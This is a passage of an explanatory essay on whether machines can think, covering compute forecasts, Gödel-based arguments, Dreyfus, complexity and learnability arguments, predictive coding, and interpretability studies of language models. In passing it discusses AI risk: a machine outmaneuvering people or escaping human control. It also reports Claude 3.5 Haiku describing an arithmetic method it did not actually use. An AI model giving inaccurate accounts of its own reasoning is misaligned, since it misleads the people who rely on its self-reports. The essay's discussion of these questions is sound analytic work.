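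Defenders of the report replied that it was never meant to pinpoint the method or the date. If training one enormous model would work, the date when someone can afford to do it is what Epoch AI calls a "soft upper bound" on the arrival date, because developers can use that method or any cheaper one they find first. Yudkowsky answered that nobody knew whether training such a model would work at all. He suspected that models built like GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, would stop improving at a level not far above GPT-3's, however large they became.

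Later events partly supported both sides. Larger training runs kept producing better models, and Astral Codex Ten finds no change of method since 2020 big enough to count as the upheaval Yudkowsky expected. The closest was the discovery around 2024 that models do better if they compute for longer before answering. But Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late. The report's failed assumption, about progress in algorithms, also concerned the growth of knowledge, which he had said nobody could graph. The biology mattered less than its prominence in the report suggests. According to Alexander, dropping every anchor except a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the result, whereas the error about algorithms was enough to make the forecast wrong by decades.

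### Data and energy in children and language models

Language models need far more words than children do to learn. A child who hears 20,000 words a day will have heard about 73 million by the age of ten. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion words and fragments of words, which is well over 100,000 times as many. A child also learns from sights, touch and other people's reactions, and no child learns tax law, organic chemistry and forty languages, but these differences explain only part of so large a gap.

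The gap in energy is also large. At 20 watts, a brain uses about 5,600 kilowatt-hours in 32 years, or roughly what an American household uses in six months. Epoch AI estimates that the data centre Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle has a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. At full power, it would use that much energy in about 18 seconds. But a developer can train a model once and then run any number of copies, while every child has to learn to read from the beginning.

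Whether these figures count against the machines depends on how we define intelligence. If intelligence means what a system can do, wasteful training makes the system expensive but no less intelligent. But a ten-year-old may well be more intelligent than a model that can pass a bar exam if intelligence means the ability to learn a lot from a little.

### Evolution as a precedent

Evolution produced human intelligence without a plan or any understanding of brains. Engineers can plan, test ideas quickly and copy what works, so they should be able to produce intelligence too, and much faster. Chalmers gives a version of this argument in his 2010 paper, alongside the one about emulating the brain.

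The evolution of human intelligence is good evidence that intelligence does not require an intelligent designer, but much weaker evidence that people will build it soon. Evolution also produced mosquitoes, which grow from an egg and find their own food, and no engineer can make one. The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth also doesn't show that it evolves easily, because anyone who considers the question must live on a planet where it evolved, even if that happens on only one planet in a trillion. And Cotra's estimate that evolution took 10⁴¹ floating-point operations covers only the activity of animals' nervous systems. Engineers who wanted to repeat the process on a computer would also have to simulate the food, predators and weather that affected which animals survived and reproduced.

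Evolution may also offer a precedent for how intelligence affects the species that has it. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, argues that general intelligence is still unproven as a survival strategy. Klotz treats intelligence as a judgement about how something handles a particular situation, so the value of intelligence also depends on the situation. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, compared with more than 450 million for horseshoe crabs. When an asteroid wiped out most of the dinosaurs, the survivors tended to be small animals that could eat many things, and mammals' brains grew larger only afterwards. Klotz's central claim is that general intelligence is the only biological strategy that creates existential threats to the species that has it. Humans acquired nearly all their means of destroying themselves, such as nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics,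 within the last century.

Some of these comparisons are uneven. Horseshoe crabs are a group of many species, most of them extinct, so the fair comparison is with primates or mammals, not with one species of ape. Intelligence also may not be the only trait that can backfire on this scale. Cyanobacteria, which Klotz praises for their staying power, filled the air with oxygen that was poisonous to much of the life of their time, and may have helped freeze most of the planet. Humans, the only species with human-level intelligence available for study, have not died out.

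Klotz's argument bears on AI risk even without those comparisons. Klotz does not deny that intelligence gives power, and a species that can destroy itself has a great deal of it. Most writers on AI risk trace the danger to machines with the wrong goals, but Klotz traces it to the ability to change the world faster than one can foresee the results. A machine with excellent goals could have that ability too. If Klotz is right, showing that intelligence makes an agent's goals good would not be enough to show that superintelligent AI is safe.

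## Arguments that human thinking is more than computation

Forecasts based on the brain assume that a computer with enough speed and the right program could do whatever a brain does. Some philosophers, physicists and biologists deny this. They argue that people, or living things in general, can do something that no program could do on any computer. If one of them is right, at least one kind of intelligence is closed to machines, and what follows for AI risk depends on which kind it is. (John Searle's objection is different, because it grants the machine its intelligent behaviour and denies only that it understands anything.)

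### Gödel's theorem

The best-known of these arguments starts from logic. About a century ago, the mathematician David Hilbert gave an exact definition of a proof, which *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) restates. A proof is a list of statements in a formal language, ending with the theorem. Each statement is either an axiom or follows from two earlier ones. For example, if the list already contains "A" and "if A, then B", the next line can be "B". A set of axioms and rules of this kind is called a formal system, and a program can check any proof in it line by line.

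In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that for any such formal system F that is consistent and can do basic arithmetic, there is a true statement about whole numbers that F cannot prove. A consistent system never proves both a statement and its denial. Gödel gave every statement and proof a code number, so that claims about proofs became claims about numbers. He then constructed a statement, G, that amounts to "F contains no proof of G".

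Suppose a formal system F could prove G, the statement that F contains no proof of G. Checking a proof is mechanical, so F could also prove that this proof exists. F would then prove both G and its denial, so it would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it contains no proof of G, and G is true. Adding G to the axioms makes G provable, but the enlarged system has an unprovable statement of its own.

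### The Lucas–Penrose argument

The philosopher John Lucas used this theorem against the idea of a mechanical mind in 1961, and Roger Penrose developed the argument in books from 1989 onwards. In outline, it runs:

1. Whatever a machine can prove, some formal system can prove.
2. If that system is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a true statement G that the machine cannot prove.
3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.
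4. So the mathematician is not that machine, or any other.

Lucas thought the first premise followed from what a machine is. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes him as saying that being a formal system in concrete form is "of the essence of being a machine".

Most critics dispute the claim that a mathematician can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if* F is consistent, and F can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency. A mathematician may be confident that a short list of axioms for arithmetic is consistent. But if F were a complete description of the mathematician's own reasoning, it would be so long and complicated that nobody could tell whether it ever leads to a contradiction.

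Human mathematical reasoning might well lead to a contradiction. Gottlob Frege spent years on a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it. As *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) notes, Turing saw that a machine that sometimes makes mistakes escapes Gödel's theorem, because the theorem applies to consistent systems. *Goedel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2021) adds that mathematicians have to choose their assumptions before they prove anything. They follow no precise method and can choose badly, and the theorem doesn't prevent a machine from doing the same.

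Penrose replies that mathematicians make mistakes but can find and correct them, and can inspect the steps by which they convince each other. His 1994 conclusion, which *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) reports, was therefore more careful than Lucas's: mathematicians do not establish truths by a procedure that they could know to be sound. They could still be using an unsound procedure, or one too complicated for anyone to know, but Penrose found it hard to believe that they were blindly following an unfathomably complex algorithm. Gödel was more cautious. According to *The Code of Mathematics* (2018), he allowed that the mind might be equivalent to a finite machine that could not fully understand its own workings.

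*Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) reports that most philosophers and logicians do not find these arguments fully convincing, although they disagree about where the mistake is. The objection about consistency seems to be enough against Lucas, but it leaves open how plausible it is, in reply to Penrose, that a procedure nobody understands could do good mathematics.

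### The AI-generated proofs of 2026

The argument predicts only that each machine will fail to prove certain statements that almost no mathematician ever needs, such as its own G. People have often also taken it to show that machines lack the insight behind difficult mathematics, but in late 2026 machines produced such mathematics.

On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, obtained with Anthropic's Claude models. The problem dates from 1859 and concerns prime numbers, such as 7 and 11, whose only divisors are one and themselves. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) gives a simple version of the hypothesis in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. The number of primes up to *n* is very close to the number expected if each whole number *x* had an independent 1/ln(*x*) chance of being prime, with an error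 of not much more than √*n*. For example, there are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis limits the error to not much more than a million, the square root of a trillion.

The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the Riemann hypothesis rather than a similar statement, and several separate checkers had accepted it.

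On 23 November Anthropic, and later the same day OpenAI, released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem. For a table of numbers with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*, and the two formulas look almost the same for larger tables too. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the determinant of an *n*-by-*n* table grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, while the permanent needs more than any fixed power. Anthropic's proof gives a minimum of roughly exp((log *n*)^(4/3)) for the permanent, ignoring constants.

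The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede report in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that OpenAI had already released a proof settling the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in fluid dynamics, in September, and solutions to hundreds of other open questions in October.

None of these results refutes the logic of Lucas or Penrose. They are proofs in formal systems, and Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out a machine finding such proofs. A program that generated every possible string of symbols and checked each one would eventually find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, if one exists, though it would take far too long to be practical. But the results do contradict the practical limit on machines that people had inferred from the argument.

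They also weaken Penrose's reason for thinking that mathematicians do not use an unfathomable algorithm, because Claude is such an algorithm. Nobody wrote the rules it uses to do mathematics, and nobody can show that everything it asserts is true. Aaronson observed in November that several AI results without Lean certificates had to be retracted, but no results with certificates did. An unreliable procedure can evidently do excellent mathematics if something else catches its errors, as colleagues and referees do for people.

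The checking of the Riemann proof provides a small example of Gödel's second theorem. Two of the checkers come with a proof that they never accept a false proof, but that proof assumes set theory. The theorem implies that any such guarantee must assume something that the checker's own logic cannot prove. Mathematicians who trust Lean cannot avoid such an assumption either.

Marcus's *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) argues that Alpöge guided the work extensively for several months and that current AI could not have done it alone. This is a reason not to credit Claude with the whole proof. A similar dispute had already followed OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. De Toffoli and Duede object that a proof should give people insight, which 17 million lines of code do not. They may be right about what mathematicians should value, but whether people can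 follow a proof is a separate question from whether a machine can find it. People can also learn from some AI proofs. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked an earlier AI proof of a weaker form of the hypothesis.

### Dreyfus and the frame problem

In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized the AI programs of his time, in which programmers wrote down facts about the world and rules for using them. He thought skilled people do not think this way. A learner may change gear at a set speed, but an experienced driver responds to the sound of the engine, the hill and the traffic without consulting a rule. Everyday rules, unlike those of mathematics, also tend to have exceptions. "Slow down near the school" hardly applies at midnight, unless there is a concert at the school, and a rule about concerts would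 have exceptions too. Dreyfus concluded that people rely on bodily skill and shared habits to apply rules, and that nobody could write these out in full.

In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a related difficulty, the frame problem. Suppose a robot carries a tray into the kitchen. The cup on the tray moves too, but the cup's colour and the piano's position stay the same. People find this too obvious to mention, but a program that reasons in logic needs it stated. With 100 possible actions and 1,000 facts, the programmers might have to write up to 100,000 statements about what does not change. Logicians later found compact ways to express that things stay as they are unless something changes them. Philosophers took up the broader and harder problem of how the robot can find, among all the facts it has stored, the few that matter now, such as that the cup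 is full, without first ruling out all the others.

Learning systems largely avoid the need to write such rules. A language model follows an algorithm, but its steps contain no statements about cups or pianos. In training, it learns to give weight to the parts of a text that help it predict the rest. This is a good answer to the claim that machines cannot deal with relevance because nobody can write the rules for it. Dreyfus was also partly right, since the approach he criticised did not produce systems with broad common sense.

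By 1992 Dreyfus had accepted that his objection to explicit rules did not apply to neural networks. He now doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it had needs, feelings and a body like theirs. Language models have no bodies, yet they can follow a story about a tray or find the relevant lines in a long computer program, so his prediction was too strong for work with text. It may hold up better for physical skills. It is also unclear how well a learned sense of relevance works in unfamiliar situations, which puzzle tests such as ARC-AGI are designed to measure.

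### New uses for an engine block

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) use the problem of relevance to argue that no algorithm can have general intelligence. They begin with affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings offer to something with goals. A step, for instance, affords climbing. Their main example is an engine block, which drives a car but can also serve as a tractor chassis, a paperweight, a wine rack or a tool for cracking coconuts. They argue that nobody can list all such uses in advance and that no use follows logically from another.

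In their view, an algorithm works by deduction from a set of objects, properties and relations that its designers have fixed, explicitly or implicitly. It can combine these in a vast number of ways, like LEGO bricks. But a person can also cut up the bricks and tape the pieces together, and no list of parts and connections covers everything that could be made this way. General intelligence involves finding such open-ended opportunities, so they conclude that an algorithm cannot have it.

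Roli and colleagues accept that a program could work out the coconut trick if it knew that the block had hard, sharp corners, that hitting breakable things against such corners breaks them, and that coconuts are breakable. They don't count this as discovery, because the program had the knowledge from the start. But a person who cracks a coconut this way presumably also relies on knowing that hard edges break shells. A program with enough general knowledge of materials could find many uses that nobody had listed. A fixed set of basic parts doesn't prevent novelty either, since people can use the 26 letters of the English alphabet to describe a tool that nobody has yet invented.

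They reply that in a learning system, too, the designers choose the data and the standard of success, so the system never decides what to look for. They believe that only living things can do this, because an organism constantly rebuilds and repairs itself, which makes some things good or bad for it. Nothing is good or bad for an algorithm in this sense, so they think it has no basis for picking out the relevant features of an engine block. They add that an algorithm's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, and that none of its actions come from the history of its own internal organisation. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, objects that such a history is just memory, and that language models have plenty of it in the numbers that training has adjusted. This answers the point about history, but not the claim that nothing is good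 or bad for an algorithm. According to the episode notes for Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), Jaeger still held in July 2026 that the ability to judge which problems are relevant is a fundamental difference between organisms and AI.

If the argument is right, machines will be unable to improvise or see a problem in a new way. Roli and colleagues apply this to mathematics. They cite Andrew Wiles's description of his work on Fermat's last theorem as stumbling through dark rooms until he found each light switch, and conclude that the insight "is not algorithmic". The proofs of 2026 count against this claim more directly than against Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem, because the claim is about how anyone discovers a proof.

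### Complex systems without adequate models

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith also think that no fixed description can fully capture the world, but they argue from the mathematics of complex systems. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) restates the argument of their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Computers carry out algorithms, which implement mathematical models. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings. Mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes, so Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

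The argument's main technical claim is that complex systems are not ergodic. In an ergodic process, the average over one long history is the same as the average over many cases at a single time. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5 percent a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a typical player wins about half the time and so loses about 5 percent a round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. After 100 rounds, the average wealth is about 130 times the starting amount, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has about half a percent of the starting amount left.

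A machine-learning system has a similar problem, they argue. Training minimises its average error on past examples, but this error is a reliable estimate of future error only if future situations come from the same distribution. People and their surroundings keep producing situations outside that distribution, so a low training error does not guarantee a low error later.

Landgrebe and Smith are materialists who, unlike Penrose, do not claim that the brain does anything uncomputable. They grant that a computer could simulate a brain if someone supplied the equations and the starting state. They doubt that anyone ever could, because a quantum description would have to cover about 10²⁶ interacting particles and their surroundings. This is a serious obstacle to an exact simulation, but Chalmers's emulation argument needs only approximate patterns of behaviour. A theorem shows that neural networks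 can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as one likes. Landgrebe and Smith correctly reply that such a network may exist even if no training method can find it, and that the theorem assumes a fixed function, whereas human behaviour keeps changing.

The larger difficulty is that a machine may not need a complete model of anything. Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the brain's ability to respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation. Brains do this without a full mathematical model of the world, so lacking one doesn't by itself show that a machine will fail. They would answer that a computer, unlike a brain, can only run models. But those models can be very partial. The baseball player in Cisek's example catches the ball by a simple method, without predicting where it will land, and a robot could do the same. Training doesn't guarantee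 success in new situations, but that doesn't mean a trained system will always fail in them.

Landgrebe and Smith make the testable prediction that AI systems will not cope with sequences of text absent from their training material. They attribute many high test scores to leaked answers. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on a popular programming test, SWE-bench Verified, after auditing 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently. It found material flaws in 59.4 percent of them, and found that leading models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. This is a good reason to distrust scores on public tests, though Landgrebe and Smith accept that bad tests do not show that an ability is missing. Leaked answers cannot explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which appeared six weeks after their paper and had not been in any training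 data. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics has fixed rules and that their argument concerns open environments, such as conversation and practical life, but this would narrow the prediction considerably.

### Whether learning from people is intractable

In 2024 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues claimed to have proved that nobody can create human-like AI by learning from data in a feasible amount of time. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) sets out the proof and explains where he thinks it fails.

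Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer who can sample situations paired with what people did in them. From these samples, the engineer has to find a program, no longer than a given length, that chooses a suitable behaviour noticeably more often than chance. They argue that this problem is intractable, meaning that the time needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. To show this, they connect it with a problem already known to be intractable. That problem is to determine whether some short program predicts a source of data perfectly or no short program does appreciably better than guessing, given a promise that one of the two is true. Anyone who could always learn a good program efficiently could also solve this second problem efficiently.

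Guerzhoy objects that the proof begins with data about human behaviour, but the step that links the two problems requires a learner that works on *any* data a computer could efficiently generate. Human behaviour is a highly structured special case. Chess players, for example, nearly always follow the rules, which excludes most conceivable sequences of moves. He points out that if the proof worked, one could replace "human behaviour" with "labels for photographs" and prove that no machine can feasibly learn to recognise the images in ImageNet, a standard collection, although machines learned to do that years ago. The same reasoning would even apply to sorting pictures into light and dark ones.

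One could try to repair the argument by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including encryption, so their behaviour includes patterns that no machine could learn. Guerzhoy answers that people need pencil and paper for such work. Learning may become much easier if the data include the intermediate steps. If the data leave out something essential, such as a secret key, no learner could succeed, but that failure would be little evidence about intelligence. He adds that learning methods are biased towards some patterns, and that a method may happen to suit human behaviour even if it would fail on arbitrary data.

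He does not claim to have shown that human-like AI is feasible. Existing language models predict people's next words far better than chance, but this cannot settle the matter either, because intractability concerns how quickly a problem becomes harder as it grows. If van Rooij and colleagues were right, machines that learn from examples would never match people's behaviour across the full range of human situations, but the published proof does not establish this.

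### Dangerous AI and human-like AI

A machine might lack something that every person has and still be dangerous. The argument for catastrophic risk requires a system that can improve AI, outmaneuver people and pursue some goal, whether or not it thinks as people do.

The Lucas–Penrose argument would not rule out such a system, because designing a chip or breaking into a computer network doesn't require knowing that one's own Gödel statement is true. The intractability proof would not rule it out either, since it concerns learning to behave like a person from examples of what people do. AlphaGo Zero became better at Go than any human without training on human games. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a broader point from Yudkowsky. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at all tasks with a definite test of success, which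 he thinks include making better AI.

Roli and colleagues say that algorithms may become powerful, with "quite impressive and general abilities", and can do harm. They still consider fears of human extinction greatly exaggerated because no algorithm will want anything, including to replace us. But the machine in Bostrom's example that calculates digits of pi does not need to want anything in their biological sense. It only has to select actions that lead to more digits, much as Stockfish selects moves that lead to checkmate without caring about the game. Roli and colleagues are more worried about machines built from living cells, which might choose their own goals and escape human control.

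Landgrebe and Smith's argument, if correct, would give the most reason to doubt that AI could be dangerous. People trying to stop a hostile machine would do things it had never encountered, and a machine that failed in every new situation would soon lose. Dreyfus's argument would have a similar effect if a sense of relevance depended on having a human body. But both arguments would have to hold in a strong form, because a machine that coped with surprises only some of the time could still win if it was much faster than its opponents or had many copies. It could also do great damage by failing if people had put it in charge of something important.

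## Whether thinking is statistical prediction

Many people accept that a machine could think in principle but deny that language models do, arguing that the models are merely statistical. This objection can mean several things, most of which are compatible with thinking.

### What "merely statistical" could mean

"Statistical" can describe how a system got its abilities. A spam filter can learn by counting how often words like "prize" appear in junk mail, and infants seem to do something similar when they pick out words by noticing which syllables tend to follow each other. The word can also describe a system's output. A forecast of a 70 percent chance of rain is statistical in this sense, although the weather service calculates it by simulating the atmosphere many times and counting the runs in which it rains. Critics of language models often mean something stronger, that a system has only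 a record of what usually follows what, with no internal model of its subject and no procedure for working things out. A phone keyboard that suggests "morning" after "good" may be like this.

These claims are independent. The weather service gives probabilities but uses a detailed model. A language model that always outputs its most probable word involves no randomness in its choice, although it learned from frequencies. A system that learned from examples of addition may have learned to add. None of the claims rules out computation, since a Turing machine can count words, calculate probabilities and look up entries in a table.

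Nobody disputes that language models learn from frequencies and produce probabilities. Whether they lack internal models and procedures is a harder question, which researchers can investigate by examining how the language models work inside.

### The brain as a prediction machine

Some neuroscientists think that prediction is also the brain's main function. In the 19th century, Hermann von Helmholtz described perception as unconscious inference, in which the brain works out the most probable cause of its sensory input. According to the modern Bayesian brain hypothesis, this inference follows or approximates Bayes' rule, which combines how plausible each explanation was beforehand (the prior) with how well it predicts the new evidence.

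Suppose someone sees a dark shape in the garden at dusk. From experience, there is a 10 percent chance that it is a cat and a 90 percent chance that it is a plastic bag. Then it moves. A cat would move 60 percent of the time, and a bag only 5 percent. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a cat:

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.06 / 0.105 ≈ 57 percent

In fog, the observer should trust the glimpse less. If a cat would seem to move 30 percent of the time and a bag 20 percent, seeing movement raises the probability of a cat only to 14 percent. *Predictive coding in psychopathology* calls this adjustment for reliability "precision weighting".

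Predictive coding is a theory of how the brain might use prediction. Engineers had already used the name for a way of compressing signals, in which a device predicts the next part of a signal from the last. In the brain's version, higher levels of the cortex send predictions down, and lower levels send back the errors in those predictions. The philosopher Andy Clark made the idea famous in *Whatever next?* (2013), which describes brains as "essentially prediction machines". The theory also covers action. Someone reaching for a cup predicts the feeling of holding it, and moving the hand makes the prediction come true.

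Karl Friston's free energy principle is an attempt to explain perception, action and learning with one quantity, free energy. The surprise of an observation is its Shannon information, log₂(1/*p*). In the garden at dusk, the total probability of movement was 0.105, so the surprise was about 3.3 bits. Free energy is the surprise plus a measure of how far the brain's current estimate is from the correct Bayesian one. An observer who saw the movement and still thought there was a 10 percent chance of a cat would have a free energy of about 4.0 bits. Changing the estimate to the correct 57 percent would lower it to 3.3 bits.

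The main criticism is that such theories can fit almost any result if researchers are free to choose the prior. Mangalam (2025), in *The myth of the Bayesian brain*, complains that researchers rarely observe priors directly and often choose them after seeing the data. If the observer in the garden turned out to be 84 percent sure of a cat, a researcher could conclude that the prior had been 30 percent instead of 10. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring or controlling the prior separately, for example by deciding how often cats appear in an experiment.

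The free energy principle is harder to test. Critics have asked why an animal that avoids surprise doesn't sit in a dark, silent room. Defenders answer that animals expect to eat and explore, so the room would soon surprise them. That may be right, but a defender could explain the opposite behaviour just as easily. *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, a forum post, calls the principle an unfalsifiable tautology, but accepts that narrower claims about the cortex could be true or false. *Thoughts on the Falsifiability of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) replies that physicists cannot strictly falsify the principle of least action either, and that such principles should be judged by how simply they describe the world.

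Experiments on the narrower claims have given mixed results. *Auditory cortex neurons that encode negative prediction errors respond to omissions* reports that some neurons respond when an expected sound fails to arrive, which is hard to explain unless the brain had predicted the sound. *Global context rapidly shapes sensory responses in V1* reports that cells in an early visual area responded strongly to images that broke a pattern, as the theory predicts. But the cells responded no less to predictable images than to neutral ones, whereas classic predictive coding predicts a weaker response to predictable images.

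If the theory is even roughly right, saying that language models only predict doesn't distinguish them from people. Prediction might still be another route to intelligence if the theory is wrong.

### From predicting text to choosing it

At each step in the first stage of training, a language model receives a penalty equal to the surprise of the next word, which is higher the less probability the model gave that word. The penalty is 1 bit if the model gave the word a probability of one half, and 2 bits if it gave it one quarter. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty.

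This specifies the task but not the method. Suppose a text contains "4,817 × 36 =". The model has probably never seen that calculation, so it can't rely on how often each answer has followed it, and the best way to predict what comes next is to multiply. But an ideal predictor of human text would sometimes predict a wrong answer, because people make mistakes.

Later training changes the aim from predicting text to producing good answers. Before training on people's preferences, developers usually have the model imitate examples of good answers. On tasks with checkable answers, the model makes many attempts, a program marks them, and training makes the successful sequences of words more probable. The finished model still assigns a probability to each possible next word, but the probabilities now partly reflect what is likely to succeed, so they are no longer a forecast of what somebody would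 have written. Calling such a model a next-word predictor describes the form of its output, just as saying that people speak one word at a time describes the form of speech.

### Stochastic parrots and the octopus

The best-known case against language models, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), came before most of this later training. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues discussed models such as BERT and GPT-3. They argued that these models can't learn meanings, because a language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings, and the training data contain only the forms. In their view, a model stitches together sequences of words according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning", and readers supply the sense because they are used to looking for a speaker's intentions. They also pointed out that models did worse on tests of understanding once researchers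 removed accidental clues to the answers.

In 2020, Bender and Alexander Koller had illustrated the argument about meaning with a thought experiment. Two English speakers live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is very good at noticing patterns. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders in the other's place. It handles small talk well. When the islander describes a new coconut catapult, the octopus can send something like "great idea", because such replies have followed such messages before. Then a bear attacks the islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, and it can't help.

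Current language models can give sensible advice about bears and sticks. Their training text contains far more about both than two people's messages would, so a defender of the octopus thought experiment can say that the models had more to copy. Whether a system that gives the right answers could still lack understanding is a separate dispute. But Bender, Gebru and colleagues also wrote that a language model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world", which they inferred from the kind of data language models learn from. Later researchers looked directly for models of the world inside language models.

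### A model of the Othello board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any opposing discs caught between two of their own. The training data contained only lists of moves, such as "C5", from 20 million games of random legal play, with no description of the board. After training, the model's top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before. The researchers then trained another copy on games that excluded one of the four possible opening moves. This copy still made errors only 0.02 percent of the time, so it had not just memorised games.

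To find out whether the model kept track of the board, they trained probes, small separate networks that predict the state of each square from the model's internal activity. The best probe was wrong about 1.7 percent of the time, compared with about 26 percent for probes of an untrained model.

A successful probe doesn't show that a network uses the information the probe finds. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) also shows that word associations alone can produce a rough map. Other researchers had read the locations of places from a language model's activity and taken this as evidence of an internal map. Barenholtz instead read locations from fixed word vectors, which summarise which words tend to appear near each other. These explained 50 to 59 percent of the variation in location, compared with 88 to 91 percent for the language model. Word vectors can carry this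 information because places in the same region share vocabulary about language, food and weather.

Li and colleagues therefore changed the model's internal activity so that the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. The model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. That is strong evidence that the model used its representation of the board, and it contradicts the claim that a network trained only on sequences of symbols can't have a model of what those symbols describe. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found similar board representations in seven language models. But these results may not extend to ordinary text, which describes a much messier world than a game with 64 squares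 and exact rules.

### Planning and arithmetic inside language models

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic had released for general use. They replaced parts of it with a more readable approximation built from "features", units that tend to respond to a recognisable concept such as Texas. They traced how features affected each other, then tested the results by changing features in the original model.

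When the researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which together with features for "capital" led to "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to "Sacramento". So the model used Texas as an intermediate step, although it also had a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

Rhyming gave evidence of planning. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" became active before the model began the next line, which ended in "a starving rabbit". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features, the ending changed, and so did the words leading up to it. When they inserted a different planned word in 25 poems, the line ended with that word 70 percent of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined,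 and their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of all the prompts they tried.

Planning also seems to depend on the model. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested the open Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where choosing "an" correctly requires anticipating "accountant". Of the five sizes whose internal features they examined, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did this reliably. Even large Qwen models seldom planned far ahead in rhyming couplets. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that information about a coming rhyme can be present in a model without controlling what it writes.

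Arithmetic gives the best evidence for the more sceptical view. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines how four language models do short sums such as 226 − 68. The researchers found many simple rules, each in a single artificial neuron. One neuron responds when the answer lies between 150 and 180, and others respond to features such as an even first number. Each slightly raises the probability of some answers, and their combined effect makes 158 the most likely. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the sums it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95 percent. They call this a "bag of heuristics", somewhere between memorising answers and following a general method. They also cite a finding that the Othello model predicts legal moves with many separate heuristics.

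Claude 3.5 Haiku's method for 36 + 59 was similar but more orderly. One set of features gave an approximate sum, near 92, and another gave the last digit, 5. Together they produced 95. The features for adding a 6 and a 9 were also active when the model predicted times in a table of astronomical measurements and the publication year of a journal volume. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its answer described the school method of carrying the one.

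A bag of heuristics is still a procedure, and if it gives the right answer often enough, it is hard to dismiss as parroting. The important difference is that long addition works for numbers of any length, while heuristics for particular ranges work only where there are enough good ones. Nikankin and colleagues tested models that treat a whole number such as 226 as a single symbol, which makes a digit-by-digit method difficult. Other models may therefore do better. Models can also write out their working or use a calculator.

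### Prediction and causes

Agüera y Arcas holds that intelligence is prediction, whatever material does the predicting, and he doesn't consider statistical prediction second-rate intelligence. As the Poggio Lab at MIT summarises his view, the same property is found from the first self-replicating molecules through to language models. In *What is Intelligence?* (2025), he writes that nobody expected a very good next-word predictor to produce "a real AI", but that this seemingly happened in 2021 with Google's model LaMDA.

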